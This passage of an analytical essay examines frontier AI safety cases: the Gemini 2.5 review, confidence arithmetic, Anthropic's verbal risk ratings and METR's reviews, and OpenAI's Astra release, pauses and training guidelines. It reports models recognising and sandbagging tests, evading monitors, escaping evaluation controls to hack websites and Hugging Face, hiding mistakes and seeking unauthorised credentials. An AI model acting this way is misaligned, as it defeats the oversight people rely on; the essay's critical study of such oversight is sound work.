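None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers set out to argue against the case, as Leveson recommends, and held it to the standard for a deployment decision without knowing whether the case had supported such a decision. Unlike the adviser on the Nimrod, they examined the argument closely, but they did so after the model had been public for a year and had no power to delay anything. The case was also out of date, because it covered only the model's immediate successors within four months, a period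 that ended around September 2025 if it began with publication.

Members of the review team noticed many of the problems on a first reading, and the team wrote that with closer contact it could have quickly rejected the case and asked for the missing documents. A developer could therefore get a useful first check of its claims and definitions before release, even if a full review took months.

### Risk and confidence in the argument

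Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to judge both how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. A developer could estimate the yearly probability of a disaster at 10⁻⁷ but be only 90% sure that its reasoning is sound. A decision-maker who sees only the 10⁻⁷ will underestimate the risk.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to combine the two. A risk estimate gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The total risk also includes the possibility that it isn't:

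total risk = P(sound) × stated risk + P(flawed) × risk if flawed

Suppose a safety case gives a risk of 10⁻⁷ and has a 1% chance of being wrong, in which event the risk is 10⁻³:

0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The total is about 100 times the stated figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of error, so making the estimate itself more precise would hardly help.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk | Compared with the stated 10⁻⁷ |
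|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 11 times |
| 0.01% | 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 times |
| 1% | 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 times |

A 1% chance of error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals checked as carefully as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital studies found that staff got the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of cases, even though lives depended on it.

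Their main example is the risk that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. One analysis estimated this risk at less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year for an American collider, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. Two researchers found a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to observe it. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below 10⁻¹² a year, so a flawed argument can still be right that a risk is low.

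*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme figure, from a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. If there is any realistic chance that the underlying physics is wrong, a probability that small adds practically nothing to the total risk.

One objection is that an error could equally mean the true risk is lower than stated. Ord and colleagues reply that an estimate close to zero has much more room to rise than to fall. In practice, nobody knows how high the risk is if the argument is flawed, but a regulator can partly get around this by working backwards from the risk limit. If the limit is 10⁻⁶ and the risk could be 10⁻³ if the argument fails, the chance of failure must be below about 0.1%, and the regulator can ask whether that is plausible.

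Developers can reduce the chance of error by adding a second, independent argument. If each argument has a 1% chance of failing, both fail only once in 10,000 times, and the total risk in the example falls from 10⁻⁵ to about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The Gemini case seems to have this protection because the model would need two abilities to cause harm, but the protection is weaker if both test results could be wrong for the same reason. If there is a 10% chance for each ability that the model has it despite the results, and these chances are independent, the probability that it has both is 1%. If the model could recognise tests and deliberately fail them, it could hide both abilities, and the probability could be as high as 10%.

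The formula applies to the Gemini case even though the case contains no number. The claim that the model "could not" cause severe harm amounts to a stated risk of zero. The entire risk therefore comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, which makes confidence in the argument the most important factor in a case of this kind.

### How much confidence a safety case can support

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that confidence in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They used invented details to fill in part of the argument about novel attacks that was missing from the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. In their version, the developer would take its model offline within seven days of a novel attack, which would cause no more than $1 billion in damage in that time.

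The seven-day claim rests on monitoring incidents, revising the safety case and following an emergency procedure. Together these take seven days only if staff move from one to the next without delay, so Barrett and colleagues wrote that assumption into the argument, where a reviewer can dispute it. They also added the defeater that staff might not follow the emergency procedure under pressure.

They then calculated how sure the developer would have to be of each part. To reach 95% confidence in a fragment with just seven parts, it needed 99.3% confidence in every one:

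0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

With 95% confidence in each part, total confidence would be about 70%. A full safety case has many more parts, and one with 50 would need about 99.9% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could be that confident in judgements about future events. Their calculation assumes that every part must hold and that the doubts are independent, so a case with several different arguments for the same claim might reach a higher total.

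Even 95% confidence in the argument would be far too low for a risk limit of 10⁻⁷. If the remaining 5% is the chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk in that case is 10⁻³, the total risk is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 500 times the limit.

Many safety engineers distrust such calculations. In one set of interviews, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and only one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute figures their own method produces, and recommend using them to compare versions of an argument. Barrett and colleagues found credible numbers very hard to get, but thought looking for them improved the safety case by revealing its weakest parts.

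A developer can also make the weaker claim that the probability of losses above a given amount is no more than, say, 1%. It is easier to be confident in this than in the claim that a model poses no cyber risk, and the decision-maker can see how much risk the developer is asking them to accept.

### The RobotCorp trial

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reused the Gemini case in a trial, published in August 2026 as *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They invented a company called RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent to write code for its products and has to consider whether the agent might scheme.

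The researchers started with Google DeepMind's argument and the review's findings. They dropped the assumption about human oversight that they had inherited from the Gemini case and developed a separate argument about checking the agent's code. This raised three timing problems. Staff might respond too slowly after detecting a problem, the agent might become more capable while the safety case was still in force, and switching off the agent would not remove its code from robots the company had already shipped.

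The resulting case supported funding more work on the agent but not deploying it. Deployment requires stronger evidence because a bad line of code in a robot could injure someone before anybody noticed, whereas failed research would waste money.

The method also tests whether the person deciding understands the case. Decision-makers record what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. A manager may be able to rely on a test's result without knowing how the test works. But if the decision depends on an assumption the manager doesn't understand, the manager has to come to understand it, explain why someone else's judgement deserves trust, or decline to decide.

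The trial is only weak evidence that the method works, because the company was fictional and the researchers were testing their own method. They designed questions to check a manager's understanding but didn't try them on anyone. They also found that real companies in RobotCorp's position would need safety cases for the general-purpose models they buy, and that developers don't currently supply these safety cases.

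### Whether the work started too late

The Gemini safety case assesses a finished model, an approach that Feakins and colleagues criticise. AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing the method's record in other industries, but engineers there build the case from the start of development. Feakins and colleagues argue that developers who only test a model at the end can't claim support from that record.

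They give examples of what a developer could do earlier: remove information about weapons from the training data, consider whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read, and ask whether its training methods reward deception. The reviewers of the Gemini case made the related complaint that tests of a product can't justify a high-stakes deployment without evidence about the process and organisation behind it.

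The best reply draws on Bloomfield and Rushby's description of ordinary safety engineering. Aircraft engineers know what the aircraft is for, so they can identify hazards and set safety requirements before they build it. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know most of its future uses, and nobody understands in detail how a trained model works. An engineer can calculate from a design whether a wing will hold, but there is no similar way to tell from a training plan whether a model will have situational awareness, so the most direct way to find out is to test the finished model.

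Before Gemini 2.5 was finished, tests of Gemini 2.0 had also given Google confidence that the new model was unlikely to reach any critical level. Google sets alert thresholds well below those levels, so that if a model stays under them, its successors should not reach a critical level before the next round of tests. This way of assessing a model in advance works only if abilities improve gradually.

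The reply explains why AI safety cases have to rely on tests more than aircraft safety cases do. It doesn't justify leaving out development, because what a test result shows depends on how the developer trained the model. If training had included similar tasks, or had penalised the model for openly reasoning about deception, failing a test would be weaker evidence that the model lacked the ability. Developers have training records that outside reviewers can't reconstruct.

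Development also affects how long a case stays valid. The reviewers pointed out that situational awareness and planning make a model more useful, so Google DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities that its safety case relied on the model lacking. Starting a case during development could let developers identify in advance which planned improvements would invalidate it.

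## Anthropic's risk reports: deciding on verbal risk levels

Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 relied on what the model couldn't do. Anthropic's reports also cover the company's safeguards and end with a rating of the remaining risk. The ratings are phrases such as "very low but not negligible", which Anthropic hasn't tied to a probability or a number of deaths. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but it doesn't appear to have withdrawn any models as a result.

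### What the policy requires

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December. Each report covers all public models and any internal models that pose significantly more risk than those in earlier reports. It must describe the threat models (the ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe), the evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, the safeguards, and the residual risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

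The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment plans can go ahead. They then share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must approve a report only if marginal risk, measured against competitors' models, plays a major role in the decision.

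Anthropic publishes the reports on a schedule, not as a condition of release. If it released a model just after one report's cutoff date, the next report could come about seven months later. Anthropic publishes a system card describing the model's tests with each release. It must also publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed.

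Outside review is required only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls this "a very high bar". The trust can also request a review, but it hadn't done so for the August report.

The policy doesn't set a risk rating above which Anthropic must stop deploying a model. Before February 2026, it committed Anthropic to reducing its models' risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment because it feared that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development. It still promises to delay a model that can automate AI research until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only while Anthropic has a clear lead.

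### How Anthropic reached "very low but not negligible"

Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, shortly after the model's launch. The company's policy at the time required such a report only for models above a threshold for automating AI research. According to Anthropic (2026), Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but confirming this had become so subjective that the company wrote the report anyway.

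Sabotage here means that a model uses its access inside an organisation to make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by distorting the results of safety research. Anthropic's staff already used Opus 4.6 heavily for coding and other work, so it had such access. The argument has four claims:

- Models trained in Anthropic's usual way are relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently.
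- Tests and monitoring found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests.
- Opus 4.6 is too limited in hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do great harm while the safeguards are in place.

The first claim rests partly on experience. Customers had used the similar Opus 4.5 for important work, and Anthropic had seen no warning signs. Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 score the company's training tasks from 0 to 100 for how strongly they might encourage a model to seek power, and no task it graded scored above 18. The scores are weak evidence, because a model with dangerous goals would have a reason to give low ones. Anthropic's experiments in deliberately training misaligned models are more informative. Those models tended to misbehave inconsistently or admit what they were doing, and Anthropic had to train one further to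 stop it from readily confessing.

Anthropic considers none of the claims sufficient by itself, but concludes from all of them together that the chance of consistent dangerous goals is very low. It is less sure about goals that appear only in particular situations, because the tests may not include those situations. It relies on monitoring and security to contain this remaining risk, which helps explain the words "not negligible".

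The words leave room for very different estimates. Suppose one reader takes the argument to mean a 5% chance of dangerous goals, a 10% chance that the tests miss them and a 10% chance that the safeguards then fail:

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

Another reader who assumes 10%, 30% and 30% gets 0.9%, or about 1 in 110. Both could call each step "unlikely", but their results differ by a factor of 18.

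The closest Anthropic comes to quantifying the risk is in a footnote to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February as the first under the new policy. The footnote gives a 50% increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of what sabotage could do, but Anthropic doesn't state the baseline likelihood. If the baseline is 1%, successful sabotage would add half a percentage point, and if it is 10%, five points. The footnote also doesn't give the chance that sabotage would succeed.

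The February report rated four threats:

| Threat | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic concluded that developing and deploying AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because doing so kept the company in a position to do beneficial work. Nobody else can repeat this test because neither the risks nor the benefits are measured in units.

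### METR's reviews of the February reports

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, received the sabotage report without redactions. METR agreed with the conclusion but found several supporting claims weak and thought they needed more analysis and experiments. It was mainly concerned that Opus 4.6 might have recognised the tests and behaved better in them. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested they could have missed more.

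METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic didn't have this evidence when it decided to release the model. A few weeks of use also provide more evidence about frequent faults than about catastrophes.

METR was more critical of the February Risk Report's section on automated research. The danger is that AI models speed up research, above all AI research, faster than society can adapt. To show that Opus 4.6 was far from automating this work, Anthropic cited a survey of 16 employees about their use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

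Anthropic had also counted one missing answer out of 16 (6%) as a "no". Even if all 16 people had said no and were a random sample of the staff, up to 17% of the staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence.

METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. Judging by the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating, but it accepted the rating because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a field of research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, updated to take account of planned corrections, still found the conclusion inadequately supported. The developer has to supply the evidence in a safety case, so this section would have failed as one even though its conclusion was probably right.

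### Why the misalignment rating rose in August

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger internal model called Model 2. It divides misalignment into three types and breaks down the risk from each:

risk = probability of misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of harm that safeguards don't prevent

This is a calculation of expected harm, but Anthropic fills it in with words:

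| Type of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, in most situations | Very low | Not stated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, in particular situations | Low when combined with harm | Included in the previous column | Low |

Much of the argument also depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to act in secret. If they could, finding no hidden misalignment would be weak evidence that there was none, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail.

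The August rating followed a series of lower ones. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from that summer's models "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The system card for Mythos 5 rated the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later section, until Anthropic changed the summary to "very low" in June.

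Anthropic raised the rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the example of an evaluation in which Anthropic's AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed this only when it reviewed old records after similar events at OpenAI. In September, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". This weakens an important part of the February argument, which treated clean test results as evidence of safe goals.

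Senior staff disagreed about raising the rating, according to The Next Web. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that the change reflected greater uncertainty. Mowshowitz pointed out that the total risk had to be at least "low", because the same report gave that rating to one part of it, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment. Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium".

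The new rating had little visible effect on deployment. Anthropic didn't broadly slow development, and it was already using Model 2 internally, though it had no plans to release it. It had reviewed the model before internal use and at first deployed it only where controls were better. Mowshowitz welcomed this but noted that the review was short and relied mostly on tests of earlier versions.

### METR's reviews of the August report

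Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much more access when it examined the risk from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low. But METR thought the models might have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. If Anthropic agreed, outside review would be required for any heavily redacted report on those models.

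In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised them as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold falls within that range, which helps explain why METR and Anthropic could disagree. Because the threshold is a number, readers can also see what they disagree about.

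### 133 million exchanges without biological filters

The August report also disclosed that Anthropic's biological filters hadn't covered the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging of suspicious messages.

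Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the transcripts for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, about 378 from exercises in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and 62 from other use. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises and found no clear misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

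The exercises deserved a closer look because Anthropic admitted that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job testing models at one of its vendors, where dangerous requests would have looked like part of the work. Even if all 30 sampled transcripts were harmless, up to about 35 of the 378 could still have been harmful, at 95% confidence.

Anthropic changed its February rating for biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low", because the original assessment hadn't considered these platforms. It also said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely. The correction came six months after the original rating and about four months after the gap closed, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have halted any deployment because of it.

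Anthropic made a larger change to deployment outside its reporting cycle. On 30 November, its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

### Words or numbers

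The best argument for verbal risk levels is that a number would seem more precise than the evidence supports, as Goemans and colleagues argued in their cyber template. Anthropic's staff couldn't agree on a likelihood of harm from automated research. Readers might also remember a figure but forget the doubts about it. Forecasters overestimated novices' success in the virus laboratory trial by a factor of five, and a global catastrophe is much harder to predict. METR's reviews also show that outsiders can criticise an argument in detail even if it doesn't include a number.

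But people understand words for probability very differently. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on intelligence estimates, described an example in 1964. In a 1951 report, he and his colleagues had called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant a chance of about 65%, but when he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

"Very low" could cover an even wider range. If it means a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people contributes 10,000 expected deaths a year. If it means 1 in 1,000,000, it contributes 10. Only the second would meet a limit of 100 expected deaths a year, but readers can't tell which one Anthropic means.

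Verbal ratings also make it hard to track changes in risk. "Very low, but higher than for previous models" could describe a risk that grew by 5% or fivefold. Anthropic's policy page says Risk Reports "quantify risk", but readers can't tell from the ratings how much the risk rose between February and August.

If Anthropic had published a numerical estimate in February, such as 1 in 10,000, the gap in the filters would have made it wrong, just as it made the verbal rating wrong. But correcting the estimate to 1 in 2,000 would have shown how serious Anthropic thought the mistake was.

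Anthropic could keep its verbal risk levels and publish a range of probabilities for each. The UN's climate panel does this, using "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%. Anthropic would need much lower ranges, because few people would call a 10% chance of a global catastrophe very low. It could also announce which rating would stop a release. Even without numbers, if Anthropic had promised not to release any model rated above "low", readers would have known in August that one more increase would block new releases.

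## OpenAI's safety cases and the dispute over letting them decide

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. By the end of the month, it had paused its most advanced training, withheld Astra's successor and published guidelines in which it asked for a written safety argument before a training run continues. It explained these decisions without giving a maximum probability, death toll or financial loss. Researchers disagree about whether safety cases should decide when AI development stops.

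### The release of Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level. It can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security controls.

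OpenAI already had another reason for caution. That summer, some of its models, though not Astra, had escaped their controls during an evaluation and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about how the models behave.

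OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and said that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Much of the published evidence compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests designed to get around its cyber restrictions | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding security systems when given the chance | 56% | 0% |
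| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests, a large improvement on Sol's 41%. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also has safeguards that the refusal rate doesn't measure, such as filters and account monitoring.

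The drop in flags is harder to interpret because, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. If Sol and Astra each misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitors caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, the flags would fall by half even though Astra behaved no better. OpenAI's findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, so they don't show that detection has fallen this much in normal use.

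OpenAI gave Astra to selected organisations first (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). It limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and acknowledged that this would also prevent some legitimate security work (Fried, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, 2026). Like Waymo's mileage caps, a small first release limits the harm if the safety assessment is wrong.

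### More pauses and a withheld model

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August under its new security requirements. On 16 September it disclosed six more incidents, including some in which models hid mistakes, looked for login credentials they weren't allowed to use, or put files on the public internet. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin (*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026) that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "responsibly scale at maximum speed".

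Four days later, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. The pause began about three weeks after the restart and lasted until 1 October. The requirements OpenAI had introduced in August therefore hadn't removed the need for another halt.

On 28 September, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October. Beaumont (2026) called this a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, while Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (quoted in IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026).

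So OpenAI does sometimes refuse to deploy a model on safety grounds. But outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 fell below "the bar", or how far GPT-6 had been above it. Withholding GPT-6.1 probably also cost OpenAI less than withholding GPT-6 would have, because customers could keep using the earlier version.

### What the guidelines ask for

The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese summary of the guidelines, the argument should cover three safeguards:

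- **Alignment training.** Staff and AI agents check the training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- **Containment.** Several layers of security keep the model inside its test environment. Testers keep attacking them to find gaps, and the company keeps records that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** The system should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically.

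Someone outside the training team then looks for flaws in the argument, independently assesses the risk, and presents both in a dissent report. This report is close to the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed. The training team has to respond to it, and the whole argument goes to senior leaders such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

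The value of three vetoes depends on how independent the reviewers are. If each has a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw, and they judge separately, at least one will notice it 87.5% of the time. If all three rely on the same misleading summary, the chance may stay at 50%. All three are also company executives. The guidelines give auditors enough access to check the argument, but no veto.

The executives responsible for a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, the company must start its procedure for pausing the affected runs. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that staff should be able to trace where a misaligned model's output has gone, such as into another model's training data, and remove its effects.

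OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability, which makes it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The explanation is fair, but it doesn't specify how far a document can fall short of a full safety case before training has to stop.

The summary mentions time limits for alerts but no maximum probability of an escape and no limit on deaths or losses. The veto holders would therefore have to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Two of them could agree that the chance of a serious escape was 1 in 1,000 and still vote differently.

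On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI had already required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. Training now runs without internet access, and the company can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

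Giving the order to pause may take much longer. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity, and expected staff to pause the work if they couldn't show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. If both limits still apply, the order could take up to an hour, and the 35 seconds are about 1% of that. Automatic stops can be faster, and OpenAI uses one when it detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

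OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on capability limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI would combine perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with other tests, but has not set an exact limit. Even an exact figure would be another capability threshold rather than a limit on harm.

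### Deciding to train and deciding to deploy

OpenAI's original framework from 2023 already had one threshold for deployment and another for further training, as Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. The two decisions need different evidence:

| | Continuing a training run | Releasing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | The model acts without permission, or someone steals it | The same dangers, plus misuse by customers |
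| Available evidence | Smaller runs, earlier versions, tests of containment | Tests of the finished model and its safeguards |
| What can change | The model's abilities, during the run | Users' methods and the tools they connect |
| How to stop | Halt the run and isolate the model | Withdraw access, though harm may already have occurred |

The Hugging Face incident shows why a good safety case for deployment isn't enough. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the evaluation, and it believes those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. A safety case for the public version could therefore have been correct without reducing the risk from the evaluation.

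A safety case for training also has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer can train a smaller version first, but then has to argue that the larger one won't suddenly gain an ability that defeats the safeguards. One solution is to approve training only up to a certain point, test the model there, and write a new case before continuing.

Small risks also add up across runs, as they do across releases. If each run has an independent 1% chance of a serious escape and a company does 20 runs a year, the chance of at least one serious escape that year is about 18%.

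Stricter checks take more computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much as the models being monitored. In eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI's vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, says the requirements vary with the level of risk. This is a sensible way to limit the extra computing, provided the company recognises a dangerous run before it starts.

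### Whether a failed review comes too late

Some people in the AI industry want outside reviewers to have more power than OpenAI's guidelines give them. Under their plan, before a company deploys a model, it would have to convince outside auditors that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If it failed, it would halt development until it had dealt with the auditors' concerns. This would slow down dangerous models without delaying safe ones, and give companies a reason to solve safety problems quickly.

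*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), an essay published by the AI Futures Project, argues that deployment is the wrong point to intervene. It compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. Someone could steal a model, or the method for making it, before the company deploys it. If a company needs nine months to secure its computers against a hostile state and starts only when a dangerous model fails review, thieves have nine months to steal the model. Westover also thinks a promise to stop later would convince other companies and countries less than stopping now.

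Supporters could reply that the review should move to the start of training, as in OpenAI's guidelines, and that the safety case should include a claim about protection against theft. An earlier review would also partly answer the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases start too late. But these changes wouldn't make a future promise more credible, and a company's research methods could leak even if it never starts the training run.

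Records of past incidents could show which side is right about timing. If most serious incidents happen during training and testing, a rule about deployment alone is inadequate, and the Hugging Face break-in is evidence for this. Developers could also publish how long they take to secure a model after the first warning. If securing a model takes much longer than a model takes to become dangerous, even a review before training would need a wide safety margin.

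### Whether anyone can make a sound case

Westover's second objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Reviewers would have to judge cases without clear principles, and could treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Long, another critic of safety cases, also says they depend on unsolved scientific questions.

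One such question is whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere. Astra scored 0% in OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident, meaning it never attacked the surrounding systems. This is strong evidence of safety if Astra learned to respect limits in general, but weak evidence if it learned only to recognise situations of this kind, and the score doesn't show which it learned.

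A developer with an unsolved problem should fail the review. The burden of proof is on the developer, so ignorance is a reason to stop, and a written case shows which question the developer still has to answer. The developer could also make a narrower claim, for example that a model is safe enough for 100 vetted researchers to use for a month. However, if the science takes decades, this rule would keep powerful models off the market for that long. Westover lists excessively long pauses as a further risk of the plan, because a hostile country might overtake the companies that stopped.

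Developers could test how reliable their evidence is by publishing predictions before a release. Suppose a developer predicts at most one serious unauthorised action per million tasks, and independent monitoring then finds 50 in ten million. That rate is five times the predicted maximum, so reviewers should trust the developer's next prediction less. A series of accurate predictions would weaken Westover's and Long's objection for common failures, but it would provide little evidence about rare catastrophes or models with very different abilities.

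### Commercial pressure and motivated reasoning

Westover expects that vague standards and pressure to continue will lead reviewers to approve dangerous models. Companies would then carry on as before but with a "stamp of approval". They would also have a reason to avoid difficult tests, because a bad result could stop their work.

How much an approval is worth depends on how often reviewers reject dangerous models. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and reviewers approve every safe one. If they also approve half of the dangerous ones, the chance that an approved model is dangerous is:

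(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) = 5.3%

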